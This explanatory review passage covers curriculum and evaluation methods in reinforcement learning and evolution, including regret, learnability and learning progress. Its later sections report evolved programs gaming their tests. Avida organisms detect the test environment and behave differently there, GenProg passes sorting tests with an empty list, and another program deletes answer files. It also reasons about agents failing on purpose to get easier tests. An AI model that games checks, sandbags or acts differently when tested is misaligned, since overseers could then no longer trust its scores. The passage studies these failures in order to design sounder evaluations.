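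Many of these methods select conditions by regret, the gap between the best achievable score in a condition and the agent's score. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal of a maze and 0 for failing. If it solves a maze 30% of the time and a perfect agent would always solve it, its regret is 0.7. In a maze with no route to the goal, every agent scores 0, so the regret is zero. Producing impossible mazes therefore doesn't help a generator maximize regret, but it would help one that only minimizes the agent's score.

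With graded scores, an impossible condition can still have regret. If a hole is too wide for the walking robot to cross, the best it can do is walk to the edge and stand still. A robot that falls in loses 100 points, so its regret is about 100 until it learns to stop.

### ACCEL: editing the conditions with high regret

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, combined regret with evolving environments in an algorithm called ACCEL. It trains one PPO agent and keeps a store of mazes or terrains, starting with very simple ones such as an empty room. It then repeats these steps:

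1. On some rounds, generate a new environment at random and let the agent attempt it without learning from it. Store the environment if its estimated regret is high enough.
2. On the other rounds, draw an environment from the store and train the agent on it.
3. Make a few small random edits to that environment, such as adding or removing walls.
4. Let the agent attempt the edited version, again without learning, and store it if its estimated regret is high enough.

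ACCEL assumes that similar environments have similar regret, so a small change to a useful maze will often produce another useful one. As the agent masters a maze, the maze's regret falls and harder versions replace it. Unlike POET, ACCEL does not require the experimenter to set limits on the score.

The approach also has some theory behind it. Michael Dennis and colleagues showed in 2020 that the agent's largest regret over all environments is as small as possible if the agent and the choice of environments reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing alone. If every success also scores higher than any failure, the agent can solve every solvable environment. But training may never reach an equilibrium, and the proof assumes that the algorithm knows the true regret.

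In the maze experiments, ACCEL agents solved 53% of mazes on a 51 × 51 grid, far larger than those they had trained on. The next best method, prioritised level replay (PLR), reached 25%. PLR also selects environments by estimated regret, but it generates them at random and does not edit them.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also used the walking robot and five of the terrain settings from POET. The table shows the share of test terrains that the agents solved, averaged over ten runs. ALP-GMM selects terrains by learning progress, the recent change in score.

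| Test terrain | PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Gaps | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (never seen in training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Standard hardcore course | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| High stumps, wide gaps and very rough ground | 1% | 2% | 12% |

The terrains in the last row meet all three conditions that Wang and colleagues used to grade POET's hardest terrains. ACCEL created many such terrains with far less computation than POET. Parker-Holder and colleagues say in one place that it used less than 0.5% of POET's simulation steps, and in another less than 0.05%. However, POET found a specialist for each of its hardest terrains, while ACCEL produced one agent that could solve about an eighth of similar ones. On six terrains modelled on those that POET had solved, nine of the ten ACCEL agents met the low bar of solving at least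 one terrain at least once in 100 attempts.

### Estimating regret

Nobody knows the true regret in most tasks, because finding the best achievable score would require a perfect agent for every condition. The two usual estimates of regret both depend on the value function, V, which PPO trains alongside the network that chooses actions. V predicts the agent's future score from its current situation.

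Positive value loss measures how much better the agent did than V predicted. For an episode of length T, it is

(1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 )

where δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ). Here rₖ is the reward at step k, sₖ is the agent's situation, and γ and λ are numbers up to 1 that give later steps less weight. Each δ is the amount by which one step went better than expected. The maximum replaces negative totals with zero, so disappointments do not count.

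Maximum Monte Carlo compares the prediction with the highest score the agent has ever achieved in the condition, R_max:

(1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) )

Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo become simple functions of the pass rate p when success earns 1, failure earns 0, γ and λ are both 1, and V correctly predicts p throughout the episode. A success exceeds the prediction by 1 − p and happens with probability p, and failures count as zero, so positive value loss averages p(1 − p), which is the learnability score. If the agent has passed at least once, maximum Monte Carlo equals 1 − p, which is the true regret if a perfect agent would always pass.

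The estimates did not behave like this when Rutherford and colleagues tested them in 2024. Their task, JaxNav, simulates wheeled robots navigating around obstacles with a laser range-finder. For one trained agent, they compared estimated regret with learnability on 2,500 maps spread evenly over the range of pass rates. Maximum Monte Carlo was unrelated to learnability and tended to be slightly higher on maps with a high pass rate, whereas 1 − p falls as the pass rate rises. Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability, but it varied so much that it was often high on maps the agent had already mastered.

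Rutherford and colleagues suspect that V was inaccurate because the robot sees only part of its surroundings. The simple case supports this, since accurate predictions would have given a much clearer pattern. They also trained agents on maps known to be solvable, using a score of 1 − p, which is close to true regret on such maps. These agents did as well as those trained by learnability. Without the check for solvability, the same score performed poorly because it favoured impossible maps. Regret therefore seems to be a sound criterion, at least in this task, and the weakness seems to lie in the estimates of it.

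### Learnability as a selection rule

Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability, does not use V. By default, it generates 5,000 random conditions, measures the agent's pass rate, p, in each, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1−p). It then trains the agent for 50 updates, with half the conditions drawn from this set and half newly generated at random, before measuring again.

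| Pass rate p | Learnability p(1−p) | Regret if a perfect agent always passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

Rutherford and colleagues interpret p as the chance that an agent has a success to learn from and 1 − p as its room for improvement. An agent that passes 5% of the time has a lot to gain but few successes to learn from. Regret does not account for how rare those successes are, and it ranks the hardest of the three conditions first.

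Measuring the pass rates takes extra episodes. An agent with a true pass rate of 0.05 has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, which makes the condition look impossible. Rutherford and colleagues limited the extra computing time by using very fast simulators. In two of their four tasks, they also gave their method fewer training updates so that it used no more computing time than the methods it was compared with.

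In their main test, they looked for weaknesses by running each agent on 10,000 random solvable conditions. They then retested it on those where it did worst, so that bad luck in the first round would not count against it. On JaxNav with one robot, all the methods had similar average scores, but agents trained by learnability did better in their worst conditions. In standard mazes, most methods did about equally well on a hand-designed set, and agents trained by learnability again did better in their worst conditions.

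Ficici and Pollack count distinctions between solvers with the same formula, n²p(1−p), but their p is the share of different solvers that pass. In Sampling for Learnability, p is the share of one agent's repeated attempts that succeed, so it depends on randomness in the agent's actions. If neither the agent nor the condition were random, every pass rate would be 0 or 1 and every condition would score zero. A population could still have a pass rate of one half because its members differ, and selection needs such differences.

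### Learning progress

Learning progress is the recent change in an agent's performance. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for a task m as

LP = P(m; πᵢ₊ₙ) − P(m; πᵢ)

where P is performance, πᵢ is the agent when the algorithm makes its i-th choice of training task, and πᵢ₊ₙ is the agent n choices later. If the pass rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4, learning progress is 0.2. ALP-GMM uses the absolute value, so it also returns to conditions where the agent is getting worse, perhaps because it is forgetting.

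The difference between two pass rates is noisy when each comes from only a few episodes. Suppose the algorithm compares ten earlier episodes with ten recent ones on a course where a random gust knocks over half the robots. The two pass rates will differ by about 0.18 on average by chance, almost as much as the real gain from 0.2 to 0.4. With 100 episodes in each group, the average difference falls to about 0.06.

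Recent results for ALP-GMM are not impressive. Parker-Holder and colleagues found that it did poorly when the number of terrain settings rose from two, as in earlier work, to eight. Ray (2026), in *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies*, tested it with only two or three settings, using PPO agents and five runs per method. In a car-racing task, ALP-GMM averaged 508 points, compared with 557 for random conditions and 617 for a schedule that steadily widened the range of difficulty. On a version of the walker, the same three methods averaged 116, 111 and 117. Ray's own method, which uses V to decide how fast to widen the range, averaged 650 in car racing and 127 on the walker. The standard deviations were all above 130, so the differences on the walker mean little.

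### Four conditions compared

The table applies the three criteria to four invented pass-or-fail conditions. In these examples, there are enough episodes to measure the pass rates accurately, and a perfect agent would always pass the solved and improving conditions. The estimated regret column uses the best score so far, as maximum Monte Carlo does, and assumes accurate predictions.

| Condition | Pass rate, earlier and now | True regret | Estimated regret | p(1−p) | Learning progress |
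|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Improving | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.2 |

All the criteria rule out the solved and impossible conditions. The random condition is the coin flip, where any agent, even a perfect one, passes half the time, so its true regret is zero. Its estimated regret is positive, because one lucky success sets the best score at 1. Learnability ranks the random condition slightly above the improving one. Learning progress correctly ranks the improving condition higher, given enough episodes.

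Learning progress also has a weakness. If an agent is stuck at a success rate of 0.5 on a course that a better walker would always finish, its learning progress is zero, just as it is on the random course. Regret and learnability would keep such a course in use.

If a condition is possible but no agent has solved it yet, its true regret is 1. The other three columns would all show zero, as they do for an impossible condition. True regret, which nobody can calculate, is therefore the only criterion that distinguishes the two.

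### Two newer estimates of regret

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps ACCEL's procedure but changes how it scores environments. It trains a network to predict what the agent will observe after each action, and adds the network's average error to positive value loss. The reasoning is that an agent may choose badly because it can't predict what its actions will do. *TRACED* also adds a term called co-learnability, the average fall in the difficulty of the environments used in the next round. This is a form of learning progress that credits an environment for improvement in other environments. It is a rough measure, because anything else the agent trained on in the same round could have caused the improvement.

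PPO agents trained with TRACED averaged 90 points across six kinds of walker terrain after 10,000 updates, compared with 50 for those trained with ACCEL. TRACED's average fell to 62 without the prediction error and to 78 without co-learnability. With five runs and standard errors of 11 to 18 points, there is fairly good evidence that the whole method beats ACCEL, but the contribution of co-learnability is uncertain. Even the TRACED agents scored below zero on stairs and gaps. In mazes, agents trained with TRACED solved 22% more than those trained with ACCEL, in relative terms, after the same number of updates, but training took about 6% longer.

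TRACED also reached hard terrain sooner than ACCEL. After 10,000 updates, 14.6% of its stored walker terrains exceeded the thresholds for at least two kinds of obstacle, while ACCEL had no such terrains even after 20,000. But prediction error can also stay high because the environment is unpredictable. The network could not learn to predict the gusts on the gusty course however long it trained, so the added term could keep that course in use.

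Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, object that positive value loss rewards environments where the agent does better than expected, although agents tend to do worse than expected in hard ones. Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, looks for lost opportunities. In its simplest form, leaving out discounting and rewards along the way, it is

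highest V during a stretch of the episode − V at the end of the stretch

Suppose an agent in a maze gets close to the goal, where V is 0.9, and then wanders to a place where V is 0.3. It could have continued from the better position, so the estimate is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The full version averages over stretches of different lengths and starting points. Because V may be too optimistic in an impossible maze, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero if the agent has never solved the maze. This also excludes solvable mazes that the agent has not yet solved.

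Mead and colleagues tested the estimate on ordinary mazes and on mazes where a locked door may block the way to the goal. In a random maze the agent can usually ignore the door, so mazes that require the key are rare as well as hard. With PLR, the new estimate did far better on these than either older estimate. Sampling for Learnability did poorly, and they suggest that an episode's final result may provide too little information in such tasks. Two mazes with a pass rate of one half get the same learnability score even if only one of them requires the key.

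The best results came from combining the new estimate with a generator, DEGen, which builds each maze as the agent explores it. The generator can learn which additions caused difficulty, and it does not build areas the agent never sees. Its advantage grew when the training mazes increased from 13 × 13 to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21. However, training took about four times as long as with PLR or ACCEL, and the comparisons used the same number of updates for every method, not the same computing time.

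### PATH: many routes from easy to hard

*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses the fact that people often know which changes make an environment harder, even if they don't know the best order. Its algorithm, PATH, follows many routes at once, each starting from an easy environment. When the PPO agent's average score on an environment reaches a set threshold, that route moves on to a randomly chosen harder version. If the agent hasn't succeeded after a set number of tries, PATH abandons the route and starts another.

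After enough routes have ended, PATH begins a second stage. It trains more often on environments with high positive value loss and starts several new routes from those the agent solves. It also continues to add easy starting points, which helps the agent keep its old skills.

The walker tests resemble those used for evolved agents, and include the hardcore course that Milano and Nolfi used in 2021. On a scale where 0% is −100 points and 100% is 300 points, PATH agents averaged about 90% (roughly 260 points) over five kinds of terrain after 20,000 updates, while ACCEL agents stayed below 60% (140 points). The next table gives the results on 1,000 terrains drawn at random from the full range of settings. Most of these terrains were too hard for every agent.

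| Method | Average score | Terrains solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random terrains | 10 | 1% |
| PLR | 15 | 2% |
| ACCEL | 18 | 4% |
| PATH | 43 | 11% |

Much of PATH's success comes from its first stage, which does not use regret. In the maze experiments, PATH never reached the second stage, yet it solved 99.4% of random mazes and 98% of a harder set, while ACCEL solved 97.6% and about 80%. On the walker, the second stage began after about 8,000 updates. Agents that continued with the first stage levelled off, while those that used only the second stage improved slowly at first and took nearly twice as long per update.

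PATH's first stage resembles Wang and colleagues' hand-built path, which failed on POET's harder terrains. But PATH trains one agent on many paths and keeps returning to easy terrain, so its results suggest that the hand-built path failed partly because it was a single path. The comparison is loose because Wang and colleagues set specific, very difficult targets, while Liu and Chen measured general ability.

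### Environments written as code

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses a language model to write new environments as Python programs. A reinforcement learning agent has to make progress in Craftax, a game of exploration, gathering and combat. Each program sets a goal for the agent and can change the map, the starting equipment and even the rules of combat.

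The algorithm starts from an environment that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variants the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. It picks among these environments with probability proportional to p(1−p), and the language model writes a new variant suited to the agent's current abilities. The new variants therefore focus on the next step that the agent has so far failed to take. A fifth of the training always takes place in the full game.

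The method improved the average return by 17% over the strongest competitor, and agents sometimes succeeded at late-game combat, where earlier methods always failed. The game gives points for simple things such as eating, so an agent could collect these and ignore its goal, making a goal within its reach look too hard. To keep the pass rates meaningful, Mitsides and colleagues add a bonus of at least twice the agent's recent average return in the full game for reaching the goal.

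The programs also create a new random layout for every episode, whereas Rutherford and colleagues intended learnability for deterministic environments. If the goal were impossible in half of a program's layouts and the agent always succeeded in the rest, the pass rate would be 0.5 and the learnability score would be at its maximum, even though the agent had nothing left to learn from that program.

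*RoboACE* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses no numerical criterion of this kind. In its system, language models plan tasks for a simulated robot arm and call on a pretrained controller to carry them out. The weights of all the models stay fixed, and only the software around the models changes, such as prompts, skills and tools.

The system alternates between revising the software that chooses practice tasks and revising the execution software. First, the execution software stays fixed while one agent uses a summary of the robot's strengths and weaknesses to choose practice tasks, and a separate optimiser improves the procedure for choosing them. Then the tasks stay fixed while another optimiser tests changes to the execution software, and the results go into the next summary. The system used 30 practice tasks at a time, and the development run has 27 recorded rounds.

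In one round, the robot could operate drawers but could not reliably combine this with other actions. The curriculum agent kept 27 tasks and added three that involved drawers, including one to put a pudding in a drawer and close it. The execution software then got clearer instructions for finding the handle, and successes on the round's 54 tasks rose from 48 to 50.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on four sets of 200 tasks. The controller's score of 96.9% on the first set, LIBERO, must come from a different test, since 96.9% of 200 is not a whole number.

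| Test set | Controller alone | System before revision | System after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 96.9% | 63.5% | 99.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 92.0% | 64.5% | 94.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO | 60.5% | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| LIBERO-X | 11.5% | 19.5% | 30.5% |

The gains were largest on the first two sets, where they mostly made up for the harm that the original software had done to a good controller. The gains on the last two sets are more persuasive, because there the final system also far outperformed the controller alone. But Zhao and colleagues report only one development run and no version with a fixed set of practice tasks, so it is unclear how much the evolving curriculum contributed.

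### Tests on evolving agents

Very little of this research has been applied to evolving agents. There seems to be no published comparison of regret, p(1−p) and learning progress as ways to choose conditions for evolved controllers. The regret estimates need a value function, which an evolution strategy does not train. An evolutionary algorithm could instead estimate regret as the gap between the best score any agent has achieved in a condition and the population's current average. For pass-or-fail results, this gap is 1 − p if any agent has ever passed and zero otherwise. Haith and colleagues' 1999 tractability rule ranked problems in much the same way.

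*The Effect of Training Schedules on Morphological Robustness and Generalization* (Barba, Yaman and Iacca, 2024) is the closest test of learning progress on evolved controllers. It uses the evolution strategy xNES and extends Triebold and Yaman's method of giving each generation a different robot body. In one version, the algorithm learns which bodies are worth choosing. A body gets a reward of 1 if the generation's best controller has a higher average score on a validation set of bodies than the average for the previous ten generations, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm favours bodies with a good record but gradually discounts old rewards, because a body that helps early may be useless later.

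This rule measures progress on the whole task instead of progress on the chosen body, so it would not favour a body merely because it was easy to improve on. But while the controllers are improving steadily, almost any body will be rewarded, so the record may be of little use for telling which body helped.

Barba and colleagues also compared several schedules that don't depend on results. Bodies drawn from a continuous range produced more robust controllers than a fixed set of 36 bodies did. Drawing mostly from the extremes of the range also improved generalisation, so variety helped even without any measure of difficulty.

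Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DART-ES*, apply pass rates to an evolution strategy directly, but the agents are language models and the conditions are mainly mathematics problems. Each update tests many slightly altered copies of a model on the same set of problems. The pass rate of a problem is the share of copies that solve it, and the algorithm keeps a moving average, p̄, of this rate. A correct answer then counts for

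c + e^(−κp̄)

where c is a minimum weight and κ sets how strongly the method favours hard problems. As with Klein and Spector's weights, a success on a problem that few copies solve counts for more.

DART-ES also replays some problems. A problem joins the replay set when at least one copy solves it, and the hardest problems in the set come up most often. A problem leaves the set when the model has mastered it or when every copy has failed it several times in a row. It can rejoin later, because each pass through the training data includes every problem.

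On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the average accuracy of five models was 73.5% with DART-ES and 72.1% with the ordinary evolution strategy. On five harder tests, the averages were 49.2% and 48.3%. The gains are small but require little extra computation, since the population's answers already provide the pass rates. Sun and colleagues point out that a large population gives a finer measure of a pass rate than the few attempts per problem usual in reinforcement learning. Pass rates for walking robots could be measured just as finely if all the agents in a large generation attempted the same courses.

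## Exploited tests and solutions that fail elsewhere

Every method for choosing conditions treats a score as evidence of ability. But evolution favours anything that raises an agent's chance of reproducing, and an agent can sometimes do that by exploiting the test without gaining the ability it is meant to measure.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria ran into this problem with Avida, a system in which small programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves and compete. Organisms that completed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without improvements in copying speed confusing the results. So after each mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant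 if it copied itself faster than its parent did.

Copying rates held steady at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they survived the test and copied quickly outside it.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performs a task with probability q looks slow in one test, and so escapes removal, with probability 1 − q. It then benefits a fraction q of the time. The product, q(1 − q), is highest at q = 1/2, where it equals 0.25. If the system had run ten tests and removed any mutant that was fast in at least one, the best q would have been 1/11 and the maximum product would have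 been about 0.035. Repeated testing would therefore have greatly reduced the benefit of performing tasks intermittently, but not eliminated it.

The problem ended when the experimenter tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This measured the same copying that determined how many offspring an organism had, so organisms no longer had a separate test to respond to. This account is a recollection without figures, but it shows that random inputs are not enough when a brief test decides whether an organism survives.

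Simpler patterns can spoil a test. Lehman and colleagues also describe an experiment in which neural networks had to learn to tell food from poison. The experiment produced high-scoring networks that ignored almost all their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

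Other tests reward the wrong behavior regardless of their order. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, was given a sorting program to fix, with tests that checked that the output was in order. It produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests. In another experiment, a program deleted the files containing the right answers. The scoring code then gave every competing program a perfect score, so selection could no longer distinguish between them.

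### Lucky winners

A high score can mislead even if no agent exploits the test. Suppose 40 agents each have a 50% chance of passing any episode, and each gets ten episodes. The best score in the group averages about 0.83, although every agent's true pass rate is 0.5. In about one generation in 26, some agent passes all ten. An experimenter who kept the highest scorer from 1,000 such generations would almost certainly have an agent with a perfect record and an even chance of failing its next episode. With 100 episodes per agent, the best score in a generation would still average about 0.61.

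The winner and some of the runners-up therefore need retesting on new episodes. If one of the 40 agents passes 70% of the time and the others 50%, the better agent comes top in only about 20% of generations, with ties broken at random. Retesting the ten highest scorers on 100 new episodes each would identify it about 70% of the time. That takes 1,000 episodes, compared with 400 for the original generation, so it is practical at the end of a run but would take a lot of compute in every generation.

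In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) evolved a single neural network, the champion, by having a slightly altered copy challenge it in each generation. At first, the challenger replaced the champion whenever it won more than half the games. The network improved quickly and then became mediocre. They blamed this on weak challengers that won through lucky dice rolls.

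They responded by playing the games in pairs that used the same dice rolls but reversed the order of play, and by moving the champion's weights only 5% of the way towards those of a successful challenger. They also raised the standard for success during the run, from three wins in four games to five in six and finally seven in eight. If the games were independent, a challenger exactly as good as the champion would meet these standards by luck 31%, 11% and 3.5% of the time.

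In the first full run, the experimenters raised the standard at generations 10,000 and 70,000, which they chose by watching an earlier part of the run. The resulting network won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good backgammon program. They then made ten more runs with the same schedule, but only one produced a competitive player. The schedule had been fitted to the first run, and in nine of the ten new runs it raised the standard too early. When they instead raised the standard whenever more than 15% of challengers had succeeded over the last 1,000 generations, all ten runs produced competitive players.

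### Mediocre stable states

Pollack and Blair also compared three fixed opponents with one that evolved. Against an early champion, a new network learned quickly while it was winning about half its games, then slowed as it won more. Against a late champion, it learned very slowly until it began to win. A network that played against its own current champion, which kept the contest close to even, did better than networks trained on any of the fixed opponents.

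An even contest can also occur when both sides have stopped improving. Suppose two players take turns losing on purpose. Each wins half its games, as two equally strong players would, and p(1−p) is at its maximum, so the results look normal, unlike in disengagement. Pollack and Blair call an outcome like this a mediocre stable state, a term that Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack also used in 1998.

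Pollack and Blair treat learning as a game between a teacher that sets questions and a student that answers them. The teacher does best with questions that are too easy if its reward rises with the student's, while questions may become too hard if their rewards are directly opposed. Letting two learners teach each other should keep the questions at the right level, but both can protect themselves by playing for draws or keeping to one familiar style of game. This can last because neither gains by changing alone.

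Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, describe how this can arise from selection, without any intent on the players' part. Suppose some players tend to steer games into a particular opening, while others happen to be good at it. As more games go that way, selection favours players who specialise in the opening, and as specialists become more common, it favours steering games towards it. A second population can break this loop by evolving opponents that beat the opening. But if both populations can steer the game, they can also reinforce each other's habits.

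Backgammon seems to make it difficult for a player to throw a game. Games can't end in a draw, the dice keep forcing players into unfamiliar positions, and an early blunder doesn't guarantee a loss. Pollack and Blair estimated winning chances by playing out positions 200 times each, and found that these chances typically stayed between about 15% and 85% as long as the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other. They conjecture that this helps explain why self-play worked so well in backgammon, but the conjecture rests mainly on that one game.

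The specialists in Cartlidge and Bullock's matching game, which won half their contests and stopped improving, were also in a mediocre stable state. Reducing virulence got them out of it, but the same formula could create such a state if λ were too low. Cartlidge and Bullock point out that a value below 0.5 would encourage problems and solvers to cooperate. With λ at 0.4, for example, the problem that wins most often has a fitness of −1.25 and one that never wins has a fitness of 0, so problems would gain fitness by losing to solvers.

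Win rates inside the system can't show whether it has settled into a mediocre stable state, so researchers have to test against opponents from outside it. The backgammon experiments used PUBEVAL, which the evolving networks never trained against.

### Could agents gain easier tests by failing?

Ofria's organisms benefited from doing badly because the test removed those that did well. Methods for choosing conditions reward success, but they also use the scores to choose the next conditions. An agent that performed below its ability might therefore make later tests easier. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests for this in evolved controllers, so what follows is inferred from how the methods work.

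In Milano and Nolfi's method, a course that agents fail comes up more often, so failing a hard course makes later tests harder, though failing an easy one might make them easier. If robots sometimes fell over on a course they could finish, the course would move into a harder group and take episodes from difficult courses. With ten episodes per agent, one such failure lowers the agent's score by up to a tenth of the maximum and the course's five-score average by up to a fifth of the range. The agent loses score immediately, while competing with 39 others, but the easier tests come later and also go to its rivals' descendants.

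In POET, by contrast, an agent that walked well on its own terrain but collapsed on unfamiliar ground would prevent harder terrain from being admitted. This would not affect the agent's training, since POET does not use the admission score to adjust the agent's weights. But lineages that pass the admission tests can spread to new terrains, and POET removes the oldest agent-terrain pairs once the population is full, so a lineage that always failed would eventually disappear unless all the others failed too.

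If mazes are selected by p(1−p), where p is the success rate, an agent that failed half its attempts at an easy maze would help keep that maze in use. However, a rival that always passed would score twice as much in it.

In all these cases, failing on purpose can spread only if it benefits the agent's relatives more than its rivals. Being closely related isn't enough. In OpenAI-ES, all 40 agents are altered copies of one parent, but they are also each other's only competitors, so ranking their scores cancels any advantage they all share.

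A divided population would be more vulnerable if each group kept its own record of difficulty and groups with higher average scores sent out more migrants. A group whose agents had made easy courses look hard might average 90%, while a better group averaged 50% on courses that really were hard. The weaker group would then spread. Testing all groups on the same conditions before comparing them would remove this advantage.

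Deliberate failure would also be difficult to detect from scores alone, because a course that every agent failed on purpose would look the same as an impossible one. A method can also choose tests badly when no agent is failing on purpose, as happened with the faulty regret estimates in JaxNav.

### Redrawing the environment every generation

An agent can do well on every test without exploiting a loophole or getting lucky, and still fail as soon as the conditions change. *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (Baxter, 2025) reports an early example from work first published in 1992.

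Baxter evolved small networks that could learn. Every neuron was either on or off, and every connection was positive, negative or absent. Some connections could change during an agent's life, following a rule that depended only on the two neurons they joined. Evolution set both the wiring and the rule. The task was to learn each of the four possible functions with one true-or-false input and one true-or-false output, such as "always true" or "the opposite of the input". The experimenter showed the network the right output for each input, then checked whether it could reproduce them. Fitness was

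1 / (1 + N)

where N was the number of errors, up to 32.

In the first experiments, the functions and examples came in the same order throughout the run, and the network updated itself the same number of times after each example. The evolved networks learned correctly under those conditions, but even slight changes made them fail.

Baxter then tested networks in several new environments each generation, randomizing the order of the functions, the order of the examples and the number of updates (from four to eight) in each one. After trying two to six environments per generation, Baxter found that five was the smallest number that consistently produced networks with a general ability to learn.

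Baxter gives two reasons why the networks didn't simply adapt to five environments instead of one. First, the five environments were redrawn each generation, so a narrow adaptation soon lost its value. Second, learning under five different sets of conditions turned out to be about as hard as learning under all of them, which made a general solution easier to find than a narrow one. The second reason depends on the task. If a general solution had needed a much larger network, redrawing the environments might have kept narrow adaptations from lasting without producing a general solution.

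Baxter also tested the best network of each generation in every possible environment. The environments combined 24 orders for the four functions, two orders for the examples in training and two in testing, and five numbers of updates. With 16 random starting states for each combination, that made 7,680 tests. Four of the five runs produced a network that passed them all, one in 35 generations. The fifth had not succeeded after 200 generations.

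In the run that Baxter presents as typical, the best fitness reached its maximum several generations before the best network could learn in all environments. Luck explains at least part of this delay. A network that can learn in only half of all environments has a 1 in 32 chance of being tested on five it can learn in. If 1,000 of the 8,192 networks in a generation were like this, about 31 on average would get perfect scores. Stopping the run at the first perfect score would probably have produced one of these lucky networks.

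### Opponents that nobody trained against

Opponents are evaluation conditions too, and evolving against only one can produce the same narrowness. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Digital Red Queen* using Core War, a 1984 game in which two or more programs, called warriors, run in the same computer memory. The aim is to crash the other warriors and be the last one running. Any warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, including another warrior's instructions, so a small change to a warrior can completely change the result.

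A language model wrote the warriors and suggested changes to them. The evolutionary algorithm grouped the warriors by how much memory they used and how many parallel processes they started, and kept the best of each group. When Kumar and colleagues removed this grouping and kept only the best warrior overall, results got worse.

A separate warrior was first evolved against each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the evolved warriors defeated or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior defeated or tied only 27.9% on average. The collection was strong because it contained a specialist for almost every opponent, much like POET's collection of agents for particular terrains.

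The main method, also called Digital Red Queen, evolves a new warrior in each round against the champions of earlier rounds. Kumar and colleagues ran it from 96 human-written starting warriors and tested the champions in one-on-one battles against 317 human-written warriors. The share of these opponents that a champion defeated or tied with rose over the rounds, whether new warriors faced only the latest champion or a longer history of champions.

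Evolving warriors against up to ten past champions instead of one did produce 77% fewer cycles, in which warrior A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Rosin and Belew's hall of fame kept old opponents for a similar reason. But as the list of past champions grows, each new one makes up a smaller share of it and changes the task less.

The human warriors are a demanding test because nearly all the training opponents came from the system itself. If the champions had only learned to exploit habits of the language model's code, they would not have become steadily better against programs written by people. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from changing the opponents, because later champions also came from more rounds of search. A fair comparison would be a warrior evolved for just as long against one fixed opponent.

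One evolved warrior defeated 80% of the human-designed ones. Kumar and colleagues chose it as an example of a strong performer, so typical runs may not do as well.

### Testing the final agent

Held-out conditions are useful only if they play no part in selection, including the choice of a winner at the end of a run. If an experimenter tests 40 finalists on the same 500 held-out episodes and reports the best score, that score is too high. For example, if each finalist passes half the time on average and their luck is independent, the best score would average about 0.55. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing the winner on one set of new conditions and measuring it on another.

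Keeping the final test separate also protects it from exploitation. Ofria's organisms evolved a response to the test environment because the test results determined which of them survived. If the final test's results don't affect which agents reproduce, evolution can't favour agents that recognise the test. The experimenter loses some of this protection by looking at the held-out scores, changing the settings, and repeating the run until the scores improve.

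Some test conditions should lie outside the training range. For the walking robot, these might include taller stumps than any in training, or a course with eight obstacles instead of five. Baxter's 7,680 tests covered every combination that evolution could have used, but none with fewer than four updates or more than eight. Baxter partly filled this gap by analyzing one successful network. It settled into a stable state from any starting state, so additional updates should do no harm. Few evolved controllers are simple enough to analyze this way, and the rest have to be tested. It helps to report scores from outside the training range separately, because a failure on a stump twice the usual height means something different from a failure on a familiar one.

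An average can hide a serious weakness. A robot that passes every course 90% of the time has the same average as one that always passes nine courses out of ten and always fails the tenth. Only their scores on individual courses show the difference. But when scores vary by chance, the lowest one tends to understate ability. If the first robot attempted 100 courses ten times each, its lowest score would average about 0.61, even though it is equally good on every course. Retesting the lowest-scoring courses, as Rutherford and colleagues did with their maps, would raise its scores on them to about 0.9, while the second robot would fail its worst courses again.
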